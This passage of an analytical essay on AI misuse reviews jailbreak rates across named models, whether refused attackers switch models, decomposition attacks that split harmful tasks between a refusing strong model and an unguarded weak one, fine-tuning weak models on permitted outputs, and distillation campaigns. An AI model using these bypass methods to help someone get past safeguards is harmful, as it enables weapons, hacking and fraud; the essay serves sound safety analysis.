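
The test was fairly easy for the models. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a model's answers, which can work better against strong safeguards but cost more. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says this wasn't the hardest possible test, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Separately, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Weaker models can also help produce inputs that get past a stronger model's safeguards.

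Some of the omissions make misuse look easier than it is. The researchers used an AI system to judge whether an answer was compliant, relevant and detailed, but they didn't check whether the answer was correct or would actually help anyone. The AI judge was probably too strict. In a sample that people also marked, it missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of the failures as successes. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and include only what the model's developer charges for each request. They leave out the attacker's time and the risk of losing an account or being arrested.

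The biggest omission is all the models that aren't hosted. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested, which makes it a real counterpart to model C. For any task that DeepSeek-V4-Pro can do, it probably doesn't matter that breaking Grok 4.5 costs $58 or that breaking Claude Fable 5 costs $14,000.

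FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models come out. Newer models are already in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that also runs jailbreaking contests. It gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
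| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These results show that the newest models still differ, and that biology isn't always the better-guarded subject. They are single successes, not universal jailbreaks, so they don't show whether Google has caught up since July.

The differences were larger in a contest that Gray Swan held from 16 to 27 November. Only 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, compared with 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. If every attempt on a given model had the same independent chance of success, a person would need about 230 attempts for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra and about six for Nemotron.

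These figures can go out of date without a new release, because developers can change the safeguards on a hosted model at any time. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, now repeats its tests of how models respond to biology questions. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models barely changed between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to 57%. That change made the model more useful and not necessarily easier to misuse, but its handling of dangerous questions could change just as suddenly.

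### Do refused people move on?

F(d) is the effort needed by someone who knows about every model, can use any of them and picks the easiest. Criminologists call it displacement when a crime prevented in one place moves to another. The claim that the least guarded model limits the safety of all the others assumes that displacement is nearly complete. If many people give up after a refusal, safeguards prevent misuse even when they don't change F(d).

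FAR.AI thinks a refused attacker is unlikely to give up. According to its announcement, the attacker may keep trying until they settle for something less severe, "make enough noise for security people to catch them", or find a model that is weak enough. This is plausible, but FAR.AI tested models, not people, and gives no figures for how often each outcome occurs.

Switching models can be easy. Timm and colleagues needed AI models to rate how harmful their test requests were, and they switched to open-weight models because the closed ones often refused. They also used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft many of the requests. They are experts, but using an unguarded model no longer takes much expertise, since anyone can download one ready-made.

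Ordinary customers mix models, but they don't always leave one for another. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied model use across different apps and found that two coding apps each used several models side by side. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it seemed to take users mainly from the previous Sonnet rather than from other companies' models. Habit or brand loyalty may have kept some people from switching. A refusal is a stronger reason to leave than a slightly better product, so this is only weak evidence that would-be criminals would stay with a model that refuses them.

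Finding a weak model also takes knowledge and patience. In Gray Swan's November contest, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants got past any model's safeguards, even though they could choose among models and Gray Swan pays prizes. Those 1,179 people succeeded 157,308 times, or about 133 times each on average. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages. Gray Swan also keeps the models in its contests anonymous, so participants couldn't look up the easiest one. Outside a contest, they could use public rankings. FAR.AI ranks models from least to most secure, and on 1 December the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched another comparison, which includes how well refusals hold up under common attacks (Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026)). Such rankings put pressure on developers, but they also save misusers some searching.

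The risk of detection affects which model a person chooses. Suppose a person who breaks model B has a 2% chance of being identified and would pay $100,000 to avoid identification. The risk adds $2,000 to B's price of $300. While C is still at 65, the floor for a task of difficulty 80 rises to $2,300, even though B's filters haven't improved. Once C reaches 82, the floor is $50 again, because nobody monitors a model on a private computer. Monitoring can therefore deter people from misusing hosted models, but it may send the more careful ones to open-weight models.

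Effort and fear probably stop some people altogether. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people, 600 of them give up, and 300 of the other 400 get what they want from another model. The refusals have prevented 700 cases of misuse without raising the floor. For scams, where the harm grows with the number of people running them, that would be a great success. It would be much less reassuring for a weapon that could kill thousands, because the 300 are likely to include the most determined people, and one of them may be enough. The floor is a better guide to the worst a determined person can do than to the total amount of misuse.

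*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a mathematical model of open-weight releases. Safeguards that sophisticated users can remove still deter a share of opportunistic misuse, but they also hinder people who use the AI model for defence. Other things being equal, they are worth including if the misuse they prevent outweighs that hindrance. The mathematical model doesn't provide the share of people deterred, which would be the most useful number to have.

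A developer that considers only its own model can easily overestimate what its safeguards achieve. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates people who try repeatedly to misuse an AI assistant. How fast a person's chance of success grows depends only on how high it already is and on the assistant. The simulation represents persistence sensibly, but it leaves out people who get tired of the assistant and try another.

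Even a person who is sure to switch eventually may need time to find a suitable model, and defenders can use that time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats this as a race, with an example in which defenders put a protection in place at an average rate of 0.5 times a year and adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 4 times a year. The chance that the defenders get there first, within one year, is

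0.5 / (0.5 + 4) × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.11

If adversaries found a substitute only once a year on average, the same calculation would give about 0.26. These rates are illustrations, not measurements, but they show why a lead of six months, for example, helps only if defenders can act before adversaries find another model.

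## Splitting a task between a weak model and a strong one

When every model that is good enough for a task refuses it, switching models doesn't help, but splitting the task sometimes does. A strong model does the difficult parts that look harmless, and a weak model that doesn't refuse does the rest.

Suppose a task has a hard part that looks harmless and an easy part that is plainly harmful. The strong model gets the hard part right 90% of the time and always refuses the easy part. The weak model gets the hard part right 5% of the time and the easy part 80% of the time. The strong model alone never finishes the task, and the weak model alone finishes it 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of the time. If the strong model does the hard part and the weak model does the easy part, they finish the task 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of the time.

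Nobody has to jailbreak the strong model for this, and the harmful part happens on a computer that its developer can't see.

### The threat model

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants and can do, for attackers who combine models. Other researchers had already argued that people could get around refusals by sending harmless-looking pieces of a task to a single model. If the attacker can also use a weak model, some of the pieces can be openly harmful, as long as they are easy enough for the weak model.

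The threat model has three ingredients:

- a set of models, M
- an adversary, who at each turn looks at everything that has happened so far, picks a model from M and an input for it, and receives the output
- a test r, where r(o) = 1 if the output o is the harmful thing the adversary wanted, and r(o) = 0 if it isn't

The adversary wins on reaching an output with r(o) = 1, and loses after N turns without one.

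If M contains one model, or several copies of it, the adversary can only choose what to type. The definition then describes ordinary misuse, including jailbreaks spread over several messages. A developer who tests a new model by itself tests only this case. Adding another model to M can't hurt the adversary, who can ignore it, and may help a lot if the models have different strengths.

The adversary also has to be limited in some way, because someone who could already write the harmful output could ask a model to copy it, and that would count as a win. Jones and colleagues describe two realistic limits. The adversary may want to automate the misuse and so have to choose a strategy in advance, or the models may be able to do things that no person can. Their experiments are mainly about automation.

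In the 2025 version of their paper, Jones and colleagues define a model as safe for a task if it fails to do the task by itself, which is roughly how developers test models. Two models can each be safe by this definition and still be able to do the task together.

### Experiments with the models of 2024

Jones and colleagues used the three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 as strong models, and open-weight models of the time as weak ones. All of these are long out of date, so the experiments are now mostly useful for showing how splitting a task works.

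The largest experiment involved writing programs with a deliberate security flaw, which someone might try to slip into a public software project. It used 100 programming exercises with three possible flaws each, for 300 cases. The strong model wrote an honest program and the weak model added the flaw. For comparison, the researchers asked each model to do the whole job in one go, and then to do both steps by itself. The two-step comparison separates the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of having a second model.

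| Weak model | Alone, in one go | Alone, in two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus refused every request for the flawed program, so it scored zero alone. People usually quote the result for Llama 2 70B, where the two models each succeeded at most about 3% of the time alone but 43% of the time together.

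The results for the two Mistral models fit this pattern less well. Each model succeeded in about a quarter of the cases without help, and both were free to download. Someone choosing from all the models in the table could succeed in 25% of cases without Claude and 50% with it, a much smaller gain than going from 3% to 43%. For Mixtral alone, the gain was 6 percentage points, which may be partly chance because each of the two scores had a standard error of more than 2.5 points.

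Llama 2 13B did badly for a different reason. A weak model is useful to an attacker only if it complies, and this one still had its safeguards. It refused about 84% of the time even when Claude had written the program and only the flaw remained to be added.

It isn't always obvious how to divide a task, so for a set of 130 hacking scripts, the weak model chose what to give the strong one. It made up three harmless tasks that resembled the harmful one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. Mixtral wrote 14 working scripts (10.8%) alone and 28 (21.5%) with help from Claude 3 Opus. No single model wrote more than 14.

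The image experiment tried to produce realistic nude pictures from captions describing adults in everyday or fantastic scenes. DALL-E 3 drew the people clothed, and an older open-weight model edited the result. Together they succeeded with 14%, 30% and 54% of the captions in three groups, while the best single-model results were 4%, 2% and 12%. The researchers graded the pictures themselves, without knowing which method had made each one.

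The last experiment tested manipulation. GPT-4 simulated social media users based on their past posts, and the models had to write messages that would make a user think worse of a politician. Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3% of the time when it tried the whole task at once, 68.0% when it divided the task and did every part itself, and 71.7% when it shared the divided task with Claude 3 Opus. Most of the improvement came from dividing the task, and adding the second model contributed less than 4 points. It contributed about 8 points in the harder task of writing messages that had to work on two users at once.

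These experiments have obvious weaknesses. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The researchers say in a footnote that some of them struggled to tell whether the code was correct without help from an AI model. They tried only simple jailbreaks and accept that better ones might have worked more often than combining models did. They respond that developers may one day make jailbreaks very difficult or impossible, and that splitting tasks between models would still work then.

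### Measuring what the strong model adds

Mistral 7B's 24% is a good reason to subtract what the weak model can do alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, call the difference misuse uplift:

misuse uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone

In the experiment with flawed programs, the uplift from Claude 3 Opus was about 41 points for Llama 2 70B and 6 points for Mixtral on the same 300 cases. Misuse uplift therefore depends on which models are paired and on the tasks, so a developer can't give one figure for its own model.

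Brown and colleagues also found that newer strong models no longer refused the hacking tasks printed as examples in the 2024 paper. Nobody needs to split a task if one model will do all of it, so the researchers wanted questions that a strong model could answer but refuses to, and that a weak model gets wrong.

They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing multiple-choice test on biology so that they became harder and more dangerous. They then put several thousand of these through three filters:

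1. GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, had to agree on the answer, which then counted as correct. This left 4,042 questions.
2. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet had to refuse the question. This left 1,227.
3. Two weaker open-weight models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs. After the researchers removed a few near-duplicates, 50 questions remained.

The team has since updated the paper with results for GPT-5. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question into smaller ones, sent them to GPT-5 and worked out a final answer from the replies. It could send at most 12 requests per question. GPT-5 got 1.3% of the questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. With splitting, the score was 45.3%, or 50.6% after the researchers fine-tuned the weak model on harmless examples to divide questions better. The best of four jailbreak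 methods reached 18.7%.

Splitting had no such advantage on models that were easier to jailbreak. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best jailbreaks scored 88.7% and splitting scored 82.0%. Splitting seems most useful against the models that refuse most reliably.

### How large the uplift from GPT-5 was

GPT-5's score of 1.3% is the wrong baseline because refusals count as zero, which put it below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Brown and colleagues report that the weak model scored close to 25%. When they had it split the questions and answer all the parts itself, it scored between 27.6% and 33.2%.

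| Compared with | Score | Gain at 45.3% | Gain at 50.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 asked directly | 1.3% | 44 points | 49 points |
| Random guessing | 25% | 20 points | 26 points |
| Weak model splitting without GPT-5 | 27.6–33.2% | 12–18 points | 17–23 points |

The researchers describe the gain as nearly 50%, which fits the top row. By their own definition of misuse uplift, it is closer to 20 or 25 points, and perhaps as low as 12 if the weak model may also split the questions. Someone who knew the answers to a third of the questions and guessed the rest would also score 50%. The gain is still real for a model that refused almost everything, but with only 50 questions, it amounts to about a dozen extra correct answers.

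The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of baseline. The last filter removed about 96% of the 1,227 questions that Claude had refused, leaving about 50. If the two weaker models had been guessing, several hundred should have survived, because a guesser gets at least four out of five wrong about 63% of the time. The weaker models must have already known the answers to most of the refused questions, and GPT-5 could have added little on those.

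The uplift applies to questions picked because the weak model fails them, and it would be much smaller across everything that strong models refuse. Choosing questions this way is still reasonable for finding out whether a strong model can help at all.

The first filter also limited the test to questions that some open-weight model had answered correctly, because two of the three models that settled the correct answers were open-weight. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with stronger open-weight models, the uplift from GPT-5 shrank. Qwen2.5-72B went from 68% alone to 78% with help, and Qwen3-235B stayed at 73%. Llama 3.1 405B gained much more, going from 34% to 71%, but it had refused many of the questions at first, and people can remove refusals from an open-weight model.

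A smaller test with 15 cybersecurity questions produced less uplift than the biology test. The strong models refused fewer of these questions to begin with, so there were fewer refusals to bypass by splitting the task.

### Two tests from 2026

Multiple-choice questions differ greatly from real misuse. Two studies from 2026 had models carry out tasks on computers, and both found that splitting tasks still works with recent models.

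Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built 253 harmful tasks, including record tampering and financial fraud, in a simulated company with databases, file storage and a chat system. GPT-4o divided each task into about six parts on average. The model under test received one part at a time and had no memory of the others, as if each request came from a different account. Three filter models checked each part separately and judged about 97% of the parts harmless.

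The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3. Six of them refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks came in parts, these six refused any part in only 6% to 17% of cases. They completed at most 2.8% of the tasks whole and between 43% and 68% in parts. The seventh, a small open-weight coding model, refused fewer of the whole tasks and completed 16% of them, compared with 32% in parts.

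To check that the tasks were too hard for a weak model, Kothamasu and colleagues gave them to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without refusals. It completed none, but it is a very weak model by 2026 standards. GLM-5.3 completed at least 43% of the tasks when they were split into parts, so it evidently has most of the necessary skills, and anyone can download it and remove its refusals. It might well complete many of the tasks whole. The study is good evidence that refusals depend heavily on seeing the whole task, but weaker evidence that an attacker needs a closed model for these particular tasks.

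*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original idea. The Microsoft team ran a weak model without refusals as an agent that could plan, run commands and look at the results. It worked on a hacking task and could ask a strong model questions. Each question went to a fresh session, so the strong model couldn't connect it to earlier ones. Jones and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that an agent like this would do better than their fixed procedure.

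The team counted a task only if the strong model could solve it, the strong model refused it under stricter instructions that the researchers had added, and the weak model failed it three times when it had the same software but nobody to ask. The weak model then got up to three attempts with help. It solved this many of the tasks that qualified:

| Weak model | Puzzles, with GPT-5.5 | Puzzles, with Claude Opus 4.8 | Real software, with GPT-5.5 | Real software, with Claude Opus 4.8 |
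|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The puzzles come from hacking competitions. The tasks with real software require an attack on a known flaw, which must work before the official fix is applied and fail afterward.

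The numbers are small, and luck accounts for some of the successes. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail three times in a row about half the time, and then has about an even chance of solving it in three more attempts without help. Luck can't explain all the successes, since Muse-Glimmer-30B solved none of its 35 cases with real software, but a result as low as 2 of 21 could easily be luck.

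The stricter instructions are a bigger limitation. With only OpenAI's own safeguards, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 puzzles when the researchers asked it directly, so a real attacker would have had no reason to split those. The experiment shows what splitting could recover if the strong models did refuse such tasks, and Russinovich and colleagues present the added instructions as a way to measure this.

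They also tested biology, using requests from eight steps of an imagined attack and a 100-point marking scheme written by an expert. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 points alone. Software that told it how to divide the work and gave it some information about the marking scheme added 13 points, bringing the average to 75.3. Letting it also consult GPT-5.5 added about 8 more, for an average of 83.1. GPT-5.5 scored roughly zero when asked directly. Grok 4.3, an AI model, marked the answers, and a higher mark for a written plan doesn't mean the plan would work.

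### When splitting fails

The invented example at the start of this section can be turned into a formula. Let s be the chance that the strong model supplies the hard part, w the chance that the weak model could do the hard part itself, and e the chance that the weak model does the harmful part and puts everything together. If these chances are independent,

misuse uplift = e × (s − w)

With the earlier numbers, the uplift is 0.80 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.68, or 68 points. It nearly disappears if s or e is close to zero, or if w is about as large as s.

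A low s means the strong model also refuses the hard part, because that part is plainly harmful on its own. The biology results from Russinovich and colleagues fit this well. Consulting a strong model helped most in the early steps, where the questions overlap with ordinary research. In one early step, the average rose from 75.7 to about 90. In a late step, where the requests were openly about causing harm, it stayed at about 78. The gains also tended to be smaller where GPT-5.5's filters blocked more of the questions.

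A strong model doesn't always answer even the harmless-looking parts of a task. In the test by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 answered only 48% of the smaller questions. A developer can lower s further by making the model refuse more, but many of the people who ask such questions are students, programmers and scientists with good reasons for asking.

A low e means the weak model can't use the help. Gemma-4-12B could consult the same strong models as Gemma-4-31B but solved far fewer of the qualifying puzzles. Factors other than size also matter. Working alone, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 tasks that involved real software. With GPT-5.5's help, Gemma-4-31B solved three more, while Qwen3.6-27B solved no more.

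On one task, Gemma-4-31B looked at the software itself, asked the strong model three questions, tested each answer and succeeded. Muse-Glimmer-30B had access to the same strong models and failed all six attempts. In each of its three attempts with Claude Opus 4.8, it asked between 18 and 27 questions. It kept asking the strong model to read files that only Muse-Glimmer-30B could open, and it repeated questions about things it had already found out. In the tests by Kothamasu and colleagues, too, mistakes in carrying out the work caused more than two thirds of the failures on divided tasks, and refusals caused the rest.

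A person can do the dividing and assembling instead, which raises e if the person is skilled. In the 2024 experiments on flawed programs and images, people worked out how to divide the tasks. But someone who can plan the project, recognise a wrong answer and fit the pieces together already has much of the expertise the task requires.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, use these conditions to select tasks for their experiments. The strong model must refuse the whole task, the weak model must be unable to do it alone, and the weak model must be able to divide it into parts that a filter should allow one by one. They built 91 tasks that meet all three conditions, but nobody seems to have measured what share of the harmful things people want to do would also meet them.

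Splitting can also be a waste of effort. Brown and colleagues got lower scores by splitting biology questions that GPT-4.1 was willing to answer than by asking it directly, presumably because splitting loses some information.

In the remaining case, the weak model is good enough to need no help, so w is close to s. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5 on the biology questions. Gemma-4-31B alone solved 18 of the 32 puzzles that GPT-5.5 could solve.

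A small uplift of this kind is not reassuring, because it can mean that the weak model does nearly as well alone. If w in the invented example rises from 5% to 85%, the uplift falls from 68 points to 4, but the weak model's success rate alone rises from 4% to 68%. The attacker no longer needs to split that task and can switch to the weak model entirely. A strong model's help then matters only for harder tasks.

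## Training a weak model on a strong model's permitted answers

Someone who splits tasks between models needs the strong model for every project, because each one raises new questions. They could instead collect a strong model's answers once and fine-tune an open-weight model on them. If the questions give the strong model no reason to refuse, the weak model picks up some of the strong model's skill without any safeguard failing.

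### How harmless answers can carry a dangerous skill

Safeguards sort requests by topic and apparent purpose, but harmless and harmful requests can require the same skills. A locksmith's apprentice who only opens doors for their rightful owners still learns how to open doors. Good answers to harmless technical questions may teach a weak model to put steps in the right order, fill in missing details and notice when one step would spoil the next. These skills also help with harmful tasks in the same field. People can remove the weak model's refusals beforehand, so the answers don't need to teach it to comply.

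*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) calls this an elicitation attack. The name suggests that the weak model already has some of the knowledge and the training draws it out.

The strong model's developer has fewer chances to step in than when an attacker splits a task. With splitting, the developer can stall the project by closing the account halfway through or changing what the model will answer. Neither would help once the weak model has been trained, because it would keep working even if the developer switched off the strong model. The weak model's owner could also use it for tasks that nobody had in mind when collecting the answers, or pass copies to other people.

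Training also has drawbacks for the attacker. It requires hardware and expertise up front, and the weak model doesn't improve once training ends. An attacker who instead splits tasks between the two models can switch to a better strong model the day it is released.

### An experiment in dangerous chemistry

Kaunismaa and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, tested the idea on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. They took four open-weight models that did not refuse harmful requests, with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on harmless answers from a strong model, usually Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They filtered out material that could help directly with weapons, so that any improvement had to come from the harmless answers.

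They measured the improvement as the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the distance between the weak model and the strong one that the training closes:

PGR = (tuned − weak) / (strong − weak)

"Weak" and "tuned" are the weak model's scores before and after training. "Strong" is the strong model's score when a jailbreak keeps it from refusing. If the weak model scores 1.0, the tuned one 1.8 and the strong one 3.0, the PGR is 0.8 / 2.0, or 40%. A negative PGR means the training lowered the weak model's score, and a PGR above 100% means the tuned model outscored the strong one.

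Even a partial gain can lower the safety floor. In the earlier example with three invented models, the open-weight model C had a capability of 65 and the best hosted model, A, had 90. If the test scores measured capability on the same scale, closing 40% of that gap would lift C to 75. The floor for a task of difficulty 70 would then drop from $300 to $50 for running C plus a share of the training cost, even though the safeguards on the two hosted models were as strong as before.

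In the real experiment, Llama 3.3 70B gained the most, with an average PGR of 38.8% over the eight tasks. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained the least, at 24.7%.

Two baselines tested whether the strong model was responsible for the gains. In one, the researchers trained each weak model on its own answers, to see whether the procedure alone was enough. In the other, they trained the models on open chemistry textbooks, to see whether public information would do as well. Both baselines produced small gains or made the models worse. But the textbooks only went up to undergraduate level, so this doesn't show that Claude's answers were better than everything an attacker could find in public.

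The researchers then varied the training material for Llama 3.3 70B. All of these figures use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model in the formula:

| Training material | Average PGR |
|---|---|
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (main experiment) | 38.8% |
| Harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |
| Harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collected in a similar way to the harmful ones | 33.7% |
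| Answers about biology | 16.9% |
| Answers about a more distant branch of chemistry | 7.4–11.2% |

The 71.1% is measured against the older model's level, which the researchers kept as the target so that they could compare results. It therefore doesn't mean that Llama came within 29% of Claude 4 Opus. In the example with 1.0 and 3.0, a PGR of 71.1% puts the tuned model at about 2.4. If the newer strong model scores 4.0, the tuned model has closed only about 47% of the gap to its teacher.

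One task, with a PGR of about 180%, also pulled the average up. If the 71.1% is a plain average over eight tasks, the other seven averaged about 56%. Even so, each newer model tested from Anthropic and OpenAI was a better teacher than the one before. The same downloaded model therefore becomes more dangerous as other companies release better models, even if its own developer changes nothing.

The comparison between harmful and harmless answers gives an idea of what safeguards achieved. By limiting the attacker to permitted answers, they cut the PGR from 50.9% to 33.7%, or by about a third. That is a real reduction, but Claude 4 Opus's harmless answers taught more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmful ones. (The researchers put those two sets together differently, so the comparison is rough.)

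A stricter filter didn't help much either. Kaunismaa and colleagues tried one of Anthropic's filters, which had held up well through thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. At first it blocked 99.92% of their harmless questions and even refused school-level chemistry questions. They then found other harmless questions that it let through. Training on those answers produced a PGR of 49.0%, compared with 47.2% for answers from a Claude model without the filter.

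The low figures for distant subjects suggest that a developer could prevent much of the gain by restricting a few closely related subjects instead of all of science. But chemists and students have good reasons to ask about those closely related subjects. The low figures also indicate that Llama learnt more than how to write like Claude, since the answers about distant subjects were similar in length and format but helped much less.

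### What the percentages leave out

The measured gain depends on how the answers are graded. Kaunismaa and colleagues first used a method from earlier research that counts the expected technical keywords in an answer. By that measure, Llama 3.3 70B had a PGR of 61.5% instead of 38.8%. The researchers trusted the lower figure more because an answer can contain all the right words and still be useless.

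For the lower figure, a jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each answer part by part with reference answers and scored it from 0 to 8, where 4 means as good as the references. Other AI models had written the references, which the researchers used as a consistent point of comparison and didn't require to be correct.

The researchers checked both methods against the judgment of chemical weapons experts, who looked at 120 pairs of answers on four of the eight tasks and chose the more useful one in each pair. The AI comparison agreed with them 88% of the time and the keyword count 75%. Always choosing the longer answer would have agreed 72% of the time, so the keyword count was hardly better than measuring length. (The researchers controlled for length in nearly all their experiments.)

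They also had an AI model plant serious but subtle mistakes in good answers. The AI comparison missed 49% of them and the keyword count missed almost 90%. Such mistakes matter in chemistry, where one wrong step can ruin the whole procedure. The PGR may still be about right if the tuned model and the strong model make them equally often, but it is too high if the tuned model has learnt to sound precise while getting more details wrong than the strong model.

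A PGR also doesn't measure how good the strong model is. When Kaunismaa and colleagues applied the same AI comparison to harmless chemistry, procedures that experts had checked scored 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.6 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.8. Closing 38.8% of the gap between the two models would bring Llama to about 1.5. The scores on the weapons tasks may differ, but a PGR of 38.8% clearly doesn't mean 38.8% of the way to a working procedure.

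Nobody in the study carried out a procedure. To make a weapon, a person would need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as good written instructions, and would have to notice when something was going wrong.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the four weak models all date from 2024. Today's open-weight models start with much more knowledge and may gain less from a given teacher, but the teachers have improved too. We don't know which change matters more, so the 38.8% figure can't predict the result of training GLM-5.3 on a current Claude model's answers.

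### Copying by the million

An attacker with a few graphics cards can use distillation, and AI companies use it routinely, often to train smaller versions of their own large models that cost less to run. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation from the adversarial kind. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

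In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through resellers. It traced the accounts using network data, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies.

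According to Anthropic, the three companies mainly wanted the ability to code, reason and use software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

OpenAI made a similar complaint to the US House Select Committee on China. It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of US models for distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google also reported attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models.

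The numbers have since grown. In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about 28.8 million exchanges that it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, as Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
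|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, over three times as many as Moonshot if Moonshot's count covers the full three months. The counts also measure how much a company used Claude, not how much its models learnt. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Z.ai used many of its exchanges to tidy up material it had already collected.

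Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the US government to act against them, so evidence from other sources is useful. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation from US models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, from November 2024, a university team used about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 to improve an Alibaba model. Such papers confirm that distillation is common, but not that the secret campaigns were as large as Anthropic says.

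NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) went further than Anthropic in September. It named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Some of its details are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's copying for two of its models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025.

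### The replies

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the accusations. Alibaba hadn't answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). In it, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, defends distillation as a widely used technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. SenseTime was later among the seven developers in Anthropic's September report.

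In July, the White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot denied building the model through distillation and credited its own innovations. Moonshot employee Randy Xia pointed out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

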